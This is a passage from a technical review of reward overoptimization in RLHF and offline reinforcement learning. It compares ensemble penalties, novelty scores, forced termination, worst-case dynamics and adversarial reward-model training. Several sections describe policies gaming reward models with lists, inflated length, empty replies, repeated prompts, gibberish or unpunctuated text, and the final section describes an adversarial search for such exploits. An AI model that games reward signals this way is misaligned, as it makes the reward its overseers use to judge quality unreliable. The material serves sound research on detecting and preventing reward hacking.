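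Ensembles of five reward models improved the results. With the largest reward models, summaries selected by a single model beat the starting model's summaries 85.3 per cent of the time, as scored by an even larger reward model. The figure was 87.3 per cent for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90 per cent for one whose members were pretrained separately.

But these two ensembles averaged their members' scores. Subtracting the standard deviation made little difference, and the plain mean usually performed best or close to it. The cautious rules did slightly better only for smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. So most of the benefit came from averaging out individual errors, and little came from penalizing disagreement. Afrin and Shihab's audit on mathematics problems, where a disagreement penalty added one correct answer in 120, is consistent with this.

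Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from the starting model than best-of-N did, and overoptimization returned. It was most common with single reward models and rarest with separately pretrained ensembles, for which the evaluator's score fell only at the smallest model size. The evaluator was trained on the same preferences as the reward models. Quality declined in more cases by the ratings of PaLM 2, a language model that wasn't trained on those preferences.

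Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific habits that the trained policies had picked up:

| Task | Change after training against the ensemble |
|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | Answers with lists rose to roughly 50 per cent, from about 8 per cent in the preference data |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled |
| Reddit summaries | The longest sequence shared with the original post doubled |
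| Faithful news summaries | Summaries became shorter |
| Faithful news summaries | Fewer summaries contained numbers |

The change in news summaries is easy to understand, because a short summary without figures contains little that could be false. The changes in length and copying exaggerated slight preferences in the data. The rise in lists is more surprising, because lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers.

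These policies were trained on the ensemble's mean, so the experiment does not directly show that a disagreement penalty fails. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained policies against each member separately, which provides some indirect evidence. Policies trained against each of the five members wrote longer Reddit summaries. If every reward model gives longer summaries higher scores, so does their minimum, and taking the minimum would not have stopped summaries from getting longer. Lists appeared about half the time for only three of the five members. The other two may have favoured lists less, so a penalty could have had some effect.

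### Why the models agree far from the data

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses that are hard to tell apart, but underestimate it far from the training data because the reward models' disagreement does not depend on distance as such. Optimization pushes responses into distant regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

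Suppose people like summaries to be up to 100 characters longer than usual but see no benefit in more. Five reward models learn only that longer is better, and add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every 100 extra characters. A summary with 1,000 extra characters then scores between 8 and 12, although it deserves at most about 1. The five scores have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of only 1.4.

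As summaries get longer, their mean score grows seven times as fast as the standard deviation. Subtracting λ times the standard deviation therefore favours ever longer summaries unless λ exceeds about 7, and a weight that large would also suppress many good responses on which the models disagree. The minimum score across the models rises by 0.8 points per 100 characters without limit. A variance penalty increases with the square of the length, so it eventually stops favouring longer summaries, but with λ = 0.5 this happens only at 5,000 extra characters. The value networks with nearly parallel gradients in An and colleagues' robot experiments had the same weakness.

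### Why the studies reached different conclusions

Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. both found overoptimization when they trained policies against ensembles without enough KL regularization, so their results differ less than the papers' titles suggest. The remaining difference has several plausible causes.

One difference is the source of the labels. In the synthetic experiments, the reward models learned to imitate another neural network, and the label noise was random. Random noise makes the reward models less accurate but does not make them favour lists or long answers. People do tend to favour features like these, and every reward model trained on human preferences can learn and exaggerate the same tendencies.

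A gold model's scores are correct by definition, so if it overrates long answers as the small models do, longer answers count as an improvement. Coste and colleagues could not have detected this error from the gold score. Eisenstein and colleagues found such errors by examining the outputs, and their comparison with PaLM 2 shows that an evaluator trained on the same preferences can miss a decline in quality.

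The amount of optimization also differed. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their policies roughly to convergence, whereas Coste and colleagues stopped most PPO runs after 3,000 steps. But in best-of-N, Coste and colleagues used 12,500 responses, while Eisenstein and colleagues used at most 64. This larger search may be why caution helped Coste and colleagues more than averaging did.

Less diverse ensembles cannot explain the disagreement, because the members in Coste and colleagues' experiments all came from the same pretrained model, which should have made shared errors worse. None of the studies varied the labels, the evaluation measure and the training length separately, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

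All these models are small by 2026 standards. Better reward models make fewer errors, but those errors can still be strongly correlated, as they were for the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested.

### Scores based on the reward model's own features

If disagreement ignores distance, a score that measures distance might do better. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, derive one from a single reward model. The model's last layer turns a prompt and response into a feature vector e, and the reward is a weighted sum of these features. The uncertainty is

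b√(eᵀM⁻¹e),

where M adds up the products eeᵀ over the preference data (plus a small constant on its diagonal) and b sets the scale. Suppose the squared features in the data add up to 10,000 along one direction and to 100 along another. A response 10 units out then has an uncertainty of 0.1b along the well-covered direction and 1b along the other.

This choice of features reduces the risk of feature collapse, which is greatest when separate networks produce the reward and the uncertainty score. Here both come from the same features, so changing the response without changing its features cannot raise the reward. But a good and a bad response with the same features still get the same reward and the same uncertainty score. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the reward error that includes a constant for whatever a weighted sum of the features cannot express, and their penalty omits this constant.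 The uncertainty score may also be too low for overlong answers if length varies a lot in the preference data, because length is then a well-covered direction in feature space.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, adapt random network distillation to best-of-N and call the result "caution". They train a small predictor to reproduce the output of an internal layer of a frozen reward model on typical responses. They use the predictor's squared error on a new response as a novelty score and subtract it from the reward. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, generated the responses, and the training prompts came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when each method selected one response out of 512.

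| Test | Reward model only | Novelty score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone reached 79.3 per cent at a smaller N and then declined, which is the usual pattern of overoptimization. The penalty removed most of the decline. It also helped on the other two tests, although the predictor had never trained on them.

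However, the novelty score alone did nearly as well on GSM8K as it did with the reward model, and better on the other tests. The main benefit therefore seems to come from choosing typical responses, with little sign that the penalty allows better use of the reward model. One explanation from Yu and colleagues is that most responses to easy problems contain the right answer, but some ignore the required answer format, and the novelty score filters those out. The reward model often preferred long, detailed explanations that were wrong or did not follow the format. A simple format check might have achieved part of the same gain.

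The choice of prediction target made a large difference. Yu and colleagues compared predicting the reward model's features with predicting the output of a random network, as in the original RND. The weight in this table runs from 0 (reward only) to 1 (novelty only), and the figures are GSM8K accuracies at N = 512.

| Weight on novelty | Reward-model features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
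| 0.4 | 76.0 | 72.1 |
| 0.8 | 81.0 | 74.9 |
| 1 | 79.8 | 72.9 |

Random features reduced the decline a little, but never beat the reward model's own best result at a smaller N. Yu and colleagues conclude that the method needs features that capture something meaningful about the task. They also found that predictors with the reward model's full architecture had about half the training error of simpler ones but selected slightly fewer correct answers, 78 to 80 per cent against 81 to 82. This fits the overgeneralization that Nikulin and colleagues saw with large predictors in control tasks.

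In their theorem, each response is a vector whose true reward depends on only some of its directions, while the learned reward also depends on the irrelevant ones. If the relevant and irrelevant parts of the learned reward vary equally, plain best-of-N loses 29 per cent of the achievable reward however large N is. Subtracting a penalty for the irrelevant part keeps the loss below a fixed amount, which becomes negligible relative to the achievable reward as N grows. This guarantee assumes that the predictor is trained only on responses without an irrelevant part, so that its error measures that part.

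In the experiments, the predictor was trained on ordinary samples from the language model, including its mistakes. A mistake the model makes often will therefore look familiar to the predictor and incur little penalty. The theorem assumes there are no such blind spots.

### What a search over 512 responses tests

Picking the least novel of 512 responses already searches for errors in the novelty score. If many wrong answers had extremely low scores, accuracy would have fallen as N grew, but with the novelty score alone it fell only 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points from its peak on the three tests. This is mild evidence that blind spots are rare among the responses this language model normally writes.

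The search can't go far beyond those responses. If the model produces an exploit once in a million samples, a set of 512 has a 0.05 per cent chance of containing it. A trained policy doesn't have this limit, because once it has found a rare exploit, it can repeat that exploit in every response.

Best-of-N sampling has a KL divergence from the base policy of at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.2 nats for N = 512. By comparison, Cohen and colleagues' policies learned to give empty replies with KL budgets of 10 and 20 nats. Yu and colleagues did not train a policy against their score, so it is unknown whether the score would hold up under training.

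### Should uncertainty lower the reward or raise it?

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, ask what single number should replace an uncertain reward when training also includes a KL penalty with weight β. They treat the reward r of each response as a random variable and derive two answers:

optimistic reward = β log E[exp(r/β)]

pessimistic reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

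The optimistic formula averages exp(r/β), interpreted as the probability that a response is optimal, over the possible rewards. High values dominate the average of an exponential, so uncertainty raises the result. The pessimistic formula assumes that an adversary can replace the believed distribution of rewards with a worse one, subject to a penalty of β times the KL divergence between them. If r is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the optimistic formula gives μ + σ²/(2β) and the pessimistic formula gives μ − σ²/(2β).

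The pessimistic formula includes the earlier rules as special cases. It approaches the mean for large β and the minimum for small β, and for Gaussian rewards it is exactly a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 2 and the other two score it −2:

| Rule | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic reward | 1.78 | 1.94 |
| Mean | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Pessimistic reward | −0.46 | −1.60 |
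| Mean minus variance/(2β) | −0.08 | −3.92 |
| Minimum | −2.00 | −2.00 |

With β = 0.25, the variance rule gives a result below all ten models' scores, and therefore below any weighted average of them. The rule can be far too cautious when a few models strongly disagree with the rest.

The derivation clarifies what each rule assumes, but it doesn't settle whether to be optimistic or pessimistic. Optimism follows from averaging exp(r/β). If a developer instead averages the usual training objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty, the result uses the mean reward, with no adjustment for uncertainty, because this objective is linear in r. Pessimism requires a further reason, such as a search that favours overrated responses.

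Hahami and colleagues report no experiments. At a KL weight of 0.01, their formula suggests a weight of λ = 50, whereas Coste and colleagues had earlier used 0.1. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of caution need not have the same strength, and they calculate that a variance estimated from five models has a typical relative error of 71 per cent. None of these rules can detect an error that all the models share.

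### Does conservative training make later hacking worse?

Another kind of pessimism keeps a policy close to its starting point during offline training, before further training against a reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this makes later exploitation worse. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, on recorded preferences with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. DPO's coefficient β controls how close the policy stays to the starting model. They then trained each of three versions against the mean score of three small reward models and measured true quality as accuracy on GSM8K.

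Sahoo and colleagues measure damage as the area under the "Goodhart gap", which is the reward models' score minus the accuracy, each divided by its initial value. Only positive gaps count. The damage was 31.1 for β = 0.31, 43.0 for β = 1.0 and 145.8 for β = 2.38. They suggest that conservative training makes responses less varied, which increases disagreement among the reward models and so speeds up exploitation.

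The evidence for this is weak. Three values fall into increasing order by chance one time in six, so the perfect rank correlation means little. The gap was also negative for most of training in all three versions, meaning that accuracy had improved more than the reward relative to their starting values. For the least conservative version, the gap reached about −3 million. This could happen if the first accuracy measurement was zero, because the formula would then divide later accuracies by a tiny constant. Any later correct answer would make the gap hugely negative, which counts as no damage, so this version's low total may be an artifact.

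The proposed mechanism also has little support. Entropy, which measures the variety of the policies' outputs, ranged only from 0.81 to 0.82 across the three versions. According to the paper's proposition, entropy falls as β rises, but the proof in its appendix shows the opposite. Sahoo and colleagues also increased the KL weight in the later training along with β, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the starting point from that of the later penalty.

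Disagreement among the reward models rose with β, from 1.80 to 2.09, even though the responses were slightly closer to the reward models' training data. This increase might be worth testing with more versions and repeated runs. The experiment does not bear directly on uncertainty penalties, because the later training used the ensemble's mean without subtracting a penalty for disagreement.

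## Countermeasures: worst-case values and forced termination

An overestimated reward can outweigh an uncertainty penalty that correctly flags an input. A hard rule prevents this by assigning every flagged input a very low value, regardless of its predicted reward.

### Termination in place of a penalty

MOReL, an algorithm that Kidambi and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies such a rule inside a learned dynamics model. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an ensemble of models predicts the next state, and MOReL classifies the state-action pair as unknown if the predictions differ by more than a threshold. Every unknown pair leads to HALT, an extra state that has a large negative reward and that the agent can never leave. HALT exists only in simulated training, so it does not stop a deployed robot. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives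 the practical measure of disagreement as the largest distance between any two models' predictions.

Suppose the model misjudges a region and promises a reward of 10 per step there, against 1 per step for walking on familiar ground. With γ = 0.9, the region looks worth 100 and walking 10. The soft rule subtracts ten times the disagreement at every step. The hard rule sends the agent to HALT when the disagreement exceeds 0.5, and HALT pays −10 per step. Both rules use the same score. The table shows the value of entering the region:

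| Disagreement in the region | Soft penalty | Termination |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40 | −80 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 100 |

With a disagreement of 0.6, the penalty is 6 per step, which still leaves the region four times as attractive as walking, and forced termination removes that advantage. With a disagreement of 0.1, the region is a blind spot. Termination is not triggered, and the hard rule does not apply even the small penalty that the soft rule would. Forced termination therefore helps when the disagreement correctly flags a region but the reward outweighs the penalty. It does not help when the disagreement is too low to flag the region. A threshold below 0.1 would catch this region, but it would also end the rollout at every harmless pair with a disagreement above the threshold.

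Termination can still block access to some undetected blind spots. Suppose the agent can reach a blind spot only by crossing a strip of flagged states, which takes one step and gives a reward of 1. With a single penalty of 6, the crossing is still worth 1 − 6 + 0.9 × 100 = 85. Termination ends the simulated episode in the strip, so the agent never reaches the blind spot. This doesn't work for a blind spot right next to the data, because there is no flagged strip to cross.

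### A bound based on the chance of reaching unknown pairs

Let p(π) be the probability that a policy π ever reaches an unknown pair in the real environment. Let V_max be the highest possible return and V_HALT the value of HALT, which must be no higher than that of any real state. Finally, let E be the most that the model's errors on known pairs can change any policy's return. The policy π̂ that training selects then satisfies, for every policy π,

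J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2E − p(π) × (V_max − V_HALT).

To see why, imagine adding HALT to the real environment, and let K(π) be the return there. HALT can only lower a return, and it lowers π's by at most p(π) × (V_max − V_HALT). The learned model with HALT differs from this imagined environment only on known pairs, so its prediction P(π) is within E of K(π). Since π̂ has the highest P,

J(π̂) ≥ K(π̂) ≥ P(π̂) − E ≥ P(π) − E ≥ K(π) − 2E.

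A policy that stays among known pairs loses nothing to HALT. The second inequality is the vulnerable one, like its counterpart in MOPO's proof, because it needs accurate predictions on every known pair that π̂ visits. The method classifies a blind spot as known, so E includes the error there. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a guarantee for a variant of MOReL that also learns the reward function.

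The bound also shows how much more a good policy may lose when HALT is given a lower value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, V_max is 100. A good policy with a 5 per cent chance of reaching an unknown pair may then lose up to 5 if HALT is worth 0, and up to 10 if it is worth −100.

In MOReL's theory, a state-action pair is unknown if the learned dynamics are too far from the true ones. Nobody can compute that distance without the true dynamics. Lu and colleagues point out that the practical algorithm uses a heuristic instead. If all the models share an error, the heuristic classifies the pair as known.

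The heuristic also makes the threshold hard to set. The largest difference between any two models grows with the size of the ensemble, so adding models makes a fixed threshold stricter. For Gaussian predictions of a single number, this difference averages 2.3 standard deviations with five models and 3.7 with 20. Lu and colleagues found that the ensemble standard deviation behaves very similarly but scales better. A false alarm also does more harm under termination, where it removes all the reward that would have followed, than under a soft penalty, where it lowers the reward at one step.

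### Ending rollouts at implausible transitions

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* combines termination with a soft penalty. Its method, MC-ETM, trains a network to assign an "energy" to each combination of state, action and next state, with low energy for real transitions and high energy for false ones. Random noise makes poor false examples because it looks nothing like a real state. MC-ETM instead compresses recorded next states to five or ten numbers, perturbs them and expands them again to produce false next states that are hard to tell from real ones.

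MC-ETM predicts the state that follows an action by searching for one with low energy. If the state it finds still has energy above a threshold δ, the method ends the rollout and counts all later reward as zero. This is stricter than the cut-off in NEUBAY, where the value network still estimates the remaining return. Below the threshold, MC-ETM applies a soft penalty. Five energy models each generate possible next states, and the penalty is proportional to the spread of the values derived from these states.

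The paper's bound has one term for each part. If π* is the best policy,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2βU(π*) + 2V_max × p(π*),

where U(π*) is the expected discounted sum of the spread over the unflagged pairs that π* visits, and p(π*) is its chance of reaching a flagged one. Because the proof charges V_max at flagged pairs, the spread, multiplied by β, has to bound the error only at unflagged ones, but these include any blind spots.

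At the paper's suggested threshold, the second term can make the bound useless. This threshold, δ, is the 95th percentile of energies in the training data, so it flags one recorded pair in 20. If a good policy meets flagged pairs at that rate, independently at each step, it has a 99.4 per cent chance of reaching one within 100 steps. The upper bound on the loss is then almost 2V_max, which is larger than any possible loss when rewards are never negative. Training suffers less because rollouts last at most five steps, but about 23 per cent of five-step rollouts would still end early.

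Counting later reward as zero is a mild form of termination. In the example above, it would still leave the first step's predicted reward of 10, which ties with walking. If rewards can be negative, as the theorem allows, a robot that expects to lose 1 per step would do better to seek out a flagged pair, because later losses would then count as zero. The implementation avoids this by never letting the value of a next state fall below zero.

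A deeper problem with the threshold δ is that the training loss doesn't determine whether the lowest energy for an unfamiliar action is above or below it. That depends on how the network generalizes. The loss compares the energies of different next states for the same state and action, so adding 5 to all of them leaves the loss unchanged. Similarly, adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change its training loss. The tuned thresholds ranged from −10 to 5 across datasets.

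The energy still correlated with the model's prediction error at 0.79 on held-out recordings of the running robot, some with added noise. This is good evidence that it detects noisy inputs, though no policy had searched for inputs with misleadingly low energy.

On 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, MC-ETM averaged 80.8, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE. Nearly half of that small gain came from a single dataset, and the researchers tuned the threshold and the penalty weight for each dataset. They also removed each safeguard in turn on three datasets of mediocre behaviour:

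| Version | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination and penalty | 107.0 | 92.7 | 76.9 |
| Penalty only | 93.5 | 89.5 | 73.6 |
| Termination only | 69.3 | 66.0 | 54.9 |

The penalty contributes much more than termination. According to the paper, this is because policies trained without a penalty still exploit prediction errors in ambiguous regions that the threshold does not exclude. That is plausible, but termination uses the energy as its score and the penalty uses the spread of values, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rule. Comparisons of MOReL with MOPO have the same flaw. A fair test would apply both rules to the same score, as in the example of the two disagreements, and tune them equally, but none of these studies does so.

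### Training against the worst plausible dynamics

Robust methods have no uncertainty score. They consider a whole set of dynamics models that fit the data and look for the policy with the best return under the worst of them:

maximize over π the minimum over T in M of V(π, T),

where V(π, T) is the return of π under the dynamics T, and M is the plausible set. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, turned this idea into a practical algorithm. Their set contains every model whose squared total variation distance from the best-fitting model, averaged over the dataset, is at most ξ. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the model to lower the policy's value, while a second training term keeps the model accurate on recorded transitions.

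The walking robot's data contain no leap that ends without a fall, so the adversarial model can predict that a leap ends in one. It can't predict falls for ordinary steps because thousands of records show them succeeding. If the true dynamics are in the plausible set, the worst-case value is a lower bound on the true value.

Worst-case values can be too pessimistic about transitions that are rare in the data. Because ξ limits only the model's average error, the model can be completely wrong about a rare transition. With ξ = 0.0001, it can predict any outcome for a state-action pair that makes up one record in 10,000. A shortcut that appears only once in the dataset may then look disastrous, even though it worked.

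RAMBO can also miss bad outcomes because it uses the policy's own value network to identify them. If that network wrongly assigns a value of 33 to lying on the ground, a fall counts as a good outcome, and adversarial training does not push the model to predict it. The lower bound also assumes that the algorithm finds the worst model in the set, but gradient steps may stop well short of it.

### Why RAMBO is hard to train

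In *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that RAMBO's adversary may have had little influence on its published results. The original implementation multiplies the adversarial term by 0.0003. Qiao and colleagues varied this weight on nine D4RL datasets. Changing it between 0 and 0.005 barely affected the estimated values or the returns. The gradients exploded on two datasets at 0.05 and on seven at 0.1. Estimated values then became hugely negative and training collapsed.

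This conflicts with the original paper, where Rigter and colleagues reported that adversarial training was crucial to performance. The two groups used different implementations, which may explain part of the disagreement. Qiao and colleagues attribute the instability to RAMBO's weight, which is fixed by hand but should adapt during training, and to the adversary's gradient, which pushes the model towards places where the value drops most steeply.

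Their alternative, ROMI, limits how far the adversary can move each outcome. For every recorded transition, it perturbs the next state ten times with noise of scale ξ and takes the lowest resulting value. It trains the dynamics model to predict next states with about that value. The model also continues to learn the recorded transitions, with weights between 0.5 and 2 that are higher for transitions that better help it match these lowest values. On the running robot's medium-expert data, ξ could vary from 0.01 to 10 without a collapse, and larger settings gave visibly lower value estimates.

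| Benchmark | RAMBO | ROMI |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, 12 datasets | 67.0 | 79.5 |
| NeoRL, 9 datasets | 42.5 | 52.5 |
| AntMaze, 6 datasets | 15.8 | 31.1 |

These are averages of the scores Qiao and colleagues report. ROMI also beat MOBILE on the locomotion datasets, where MOBILE averaged 71.5. However, they stopped all methods after a million training steps, and MOBILE's published average after three million is 80.0. They chose ξ for each dataset by how well it performed, so the results again depend on access to the environment.

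Ten random perturbations can miss much of the worst-case drop in value. If the value changes linearly and the state has 17 numbers, as in HalfCheetah, the worst of ten random directions produces only a little over a third of the largest possible drop. Raising the number of perturbations to 30 barely changed the returns, and a larger ξ can make up for the shortfall on recorded transitions.

Unrecorded actions are a more serious difficulty. ROMI learns its caution from recorded transitions and relies on the network to extend it to other actions. Qiao and colleagues prove that the learned value can exceed the true one by at most

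γε/(1 − γ),

where ε is the largest mismatch between the model's predicted value and the intended cautious value on any pair in the rollouts. With γ = 0.99, a mismatch of 1 allows an overestimate of 99. Their proof also computes the "true" value using dynamics fitted to the dataset. If those dynamics wrongly predict that a leap succeeds, the resulting error comes on top of this limit.

### An ensemble as the plausible set

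*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler adversary. The plausible set is an ensemble of dynamics models, and each Bellman backup uses the model that gives the lowest target. If three models predict that a leap leads to states worth 14, 12 and 0, the backup uses 0, but if all three wrongly predict 14, it uses 14. Like taking the minimum over several reward models, the method therefore can't correct an error that all the models share. Lin and colleagues show that estimated values drop sharply where the models disagree, which confirms that the mechanism works as designed but can't reveal errors on which the models agree.

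Replacing the worst-case choice with a randomly chosen member of the same ensemble lowered returns on all 18 locomotion datasets, typically by about 10 per cent and by 72 per cent on random hopper data. Results also varied more between runs. This is cleaner evidence than most comparisons of algorithms because the models stayed the same. It shows that the caution helped, but not that a worst case is better than a soft penalty, because the alternative had no penalty.

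Choosing the worst model separately at every step can be too cautious. Suppose a route yields a reward of 8 but crosses two slopes. One model predicts a slip on the first slope, another predicts a slip on the second, and each slip reduces the reward by 5. The route is worth 3 under either model. The worst-case backup assumes both slips, although neither model predicts both, so it values the route at −2 and the robot stays where it is.

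The full method averaged 89.1, against 68.0 for RAMBO and 65.1 for MOReL. The older methods did especially badly on the three datasets that contain only expert behaviour, where MOReL averaged 50.5 and RAMBO 43.6, while the full method averaged 105.6. A policy that copied the experts would have scored about 100. Excessive caution is a natural explanation for the older methods' low scores, because almost everything off the expert's path is unfamiliar in such narrow data. Undetected errors could also have caused them, and the scores alone do not show which was responsible. The full method also keeps each policy close to the previous one and caps every value at 1/(1 − γ), and the cap alone would stop values from growing without limit.

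Planning for the worst model may be unnecessary. An earlier method that plans for a bad percentile of the plausible models averaged 88.2 on the same 18 datasets and outperformed the worst-case method on seven of them.

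## Countermeasures: retraining the penalty on what the policy visits

Worst-case methods use whatever score or set of models the dataset produced. Researchers can also keep correcting the score, or the estimate it protects, on the inputs the policy chooses, which concentrates training where blind spots do harm. Deciding what the networks should learn on those inputs is hard, because the obvious update makes the problem worse.

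### Which way the update should go

Suppose random network distillation (RND) gives the robot's leap a novelty score of 0.8. With a weight of 30, the penalty is 24, which lowers the leap's estimated value from 30 to 6, so the policy chooses walking, valued at 10. A researcher then adds the policy's recent choices, including leaps, to the predictor's training data. The predictor learns to match its target on leaps, and their score drops to 0.05. The penalty falls to 1.5 and the leap's value rises to 28.5, so the policy chooses leaping, even though the retraining added no information about what happens when the robot leaps.

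The same update is right for an agent that explores, because the agent has actually made the leap and recorded the fall. Once the value network has trained on that record, the leap no longer needs a penalty. If only the predictor trains on it, the value estimate of 30 stays in place without the penalty that offset it.

An offline policy gets no such records. It visits an action only by proposing it in a value target or by taking it inside a learned model, and a simulated outcome is not evidence about the real one. Training can still use the visited inputs as negative examples, by raising their uncertainty scores or lowering their estimated values. Since their real outcomes haven't been observed, every such method has to assume something about how bad they are.

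### Lowering values at the policy's own actions

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take their negative examples from the policy itself. Their method, PBRL, trains several value networks, each towards its own target, with the usual penalty for disagreement at the next action. It also takes states from the dataset, draws an action for each from the current policy, and trains network k on that pair towards

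Qₖ(s, a) − βU(s, a),

where U is the standard deviation of the networks' predictions. If the networks value the leap at 30 on average with a standard deviation of 6, and β = 1, each network's target is 6 below its own prediction. Later updates lower the targets further for as long as the networks disagree, down to a floor of zero. In practice β starts large and shrinks during training.

PBRL therefore treats a sampled action as bad to the extent that the networks' value estimates for it differ. If every estimate for the leap is 30, U is zero, the target is 30 and the estimates don't change. Bai and colleagues also tried a harsher approach, training the value of every sampled action towards zero. This would correct even an error shared by all the networks, but it made the values too pessimistic and hurt performance, because some of the actions a policy proposes are good.

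Much of PBRL's performance seems to come from the sampled actions. The ordinary penalty worked best with a weight between 0.0001 and 0.01, and at those weights a disagreement of 6 lowers a target by at most 0.06. When Bai and colleagues replaced the sampling with other regularizers, including spectral normalization, none gave reasonable results. On 15 locomotion datasets, PBRL averaged 74.4, compared with 67.6 for the best earlier method in the comparison.

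Bai and colleagues also found that the networks' uncertainty was lowest for recorded actions, slightly higher for recorded actions with a little added noise, and high for random actions. The estimated values of the policy's own actions stayed close to those of recorded actions, and they conclude from this that the values do not suffer from extrapolation error. But this only compares the networks' estimates with each other, and a moderate estimate can still be too high.

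PBRL comes with a theorem for rewards and dynamics that are linear in known features. If the target at every sampled point is the correct Bellman backup, and the sampled points cover every feature direction, the score is a valid uncertainty quantifier in the sense of Jin and colleagues. The score here has the same form as the one that Zhang, Ton and colleagues compute from a reward model's features, so it falls along a feature direction as training points accumulate there, whether they are sampled or recorded. If sampled points raise the sum of squared features along a direction from 1 to 100, the score there falls from 1 to 0.1. The drop is the same as in the RND example, but here the correct backups justify it. However, Bai and colleagues call the correct backup for an unrecorded action "impossible to obtain in practice", because it requires knowing what the action leads to. The algorithm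 uses its own lowered estimate instead, so the theorem does not cover it.

### Random actions as negative examples

The score network in *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation*, called a Morse network, gets its negative examples from uniformly random actions. It computes

M(s, a) = exp(−c‖f(s, a) − a‖²),

where 1 means familiar and c is a constant. The network f receives the action as an input and has to reproduce it, so it could reach a score of 1 everywhere just by copying. Training prevents this by raising M on recorded actions and lowering it on random ones.

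The loss treats random actions as bad but allows for some of them resembling good recorded ones. For a perfectly flexible network, the best M is the action's density in the dataset divided by its density under uniform sampling, capped at 1. The method therefore assumes that an action is suspect if it appears less often in the dataset than it would under uniform sampling.

That standard is lenient when actions have several dimensions. Suppose each of six joint torques ranges from −1 to 1, and the recorded actions are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. At the centre of the data, the recorded density is about 258,000 times the uniform density. An action can lie twice as far from the centre as a typical recorded action before the ideal score drops below 1. This may partly explain why most scores were high during policy training. The method uses 1 − M to scale how strongly conservative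 Q-learning (CQL) lowers the values of the policy's actions, and the high scores made this regularization too weak until the researchers rescaled it.

The Morse network trains once, before the policy does, so it gets no new negative examples if the policy later moves into a blind spot. Even an overrated region that covers a fifth of the range in each of six dimensions contains only about one in 16,000 random actions. PBRL's samples would follow the policy into such a region, but they would help only if the value networks disagreed there.

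The method collects new labels by periodically asking an oracle whether the policy's action or the recorded one is better. It discards policy actions with low M, then prioritizes those furthest from the recorded actions. These are good places to look for blind spots, since each is far from the recorded action but scored as familiar. However, the oracle's answers enter the CQL term and are not used to train the Morse network. The weight of the CQL term approaches zero as M approaches 1, so judging an action in a deep blind spot to be worse has almost no effect.

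With 90,000 such queries, the method averaged 91.4 on nine locomotion datasets, compared with 79.1 for plain CQL. The oracle was the value function of a stronger policy that had trained in the environment, so the gain does not show how good the uncertainty score is.

### A second policy that searches for blind spots

A language model can generate its own negative examples if it trains to find responses that a reward model overrates. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, call their version of this Adv-RM. An adversarial policy attacks one reward model, R₁, with the help of another, R₂. Its reward for a response is

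R₁ − λR₂

as long as R₁ scores the response above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt, and much lower otherwise. Both models' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The weight λ on R₂ was between 8 and 12, so that the search would favour responses that score far below average under R₂. For example, suppose response A scores 1 under R₁ and −3 under R₂, while response B scores 5 and 0. The unweighted difference is larger for B (5 against 4), although B's score under R₂ is average. With λ = 10, the weighted difference is 31 for A and 5 for B. Setting the two weights equal cut the attack's success rate from 93 to 16 per cent.

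A synthetic test used a gold model as the standard of quality. An attack succeeded if R₁ scored the response above average and the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts. Ordinary training against R₁, run for three times the best number of steps, succeeded on 1.3 per cent. Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models. The table shows how often each judge preferred an ordinary response to one that the reward model had scored higher.

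| Reward model | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

No other attack succeeded more than 24 per cent of the time, as judged by the human annotators. The first model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the second to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Llama 405B missed most of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron, a model from its own family, so a language model may be a poor judge of such attacks.

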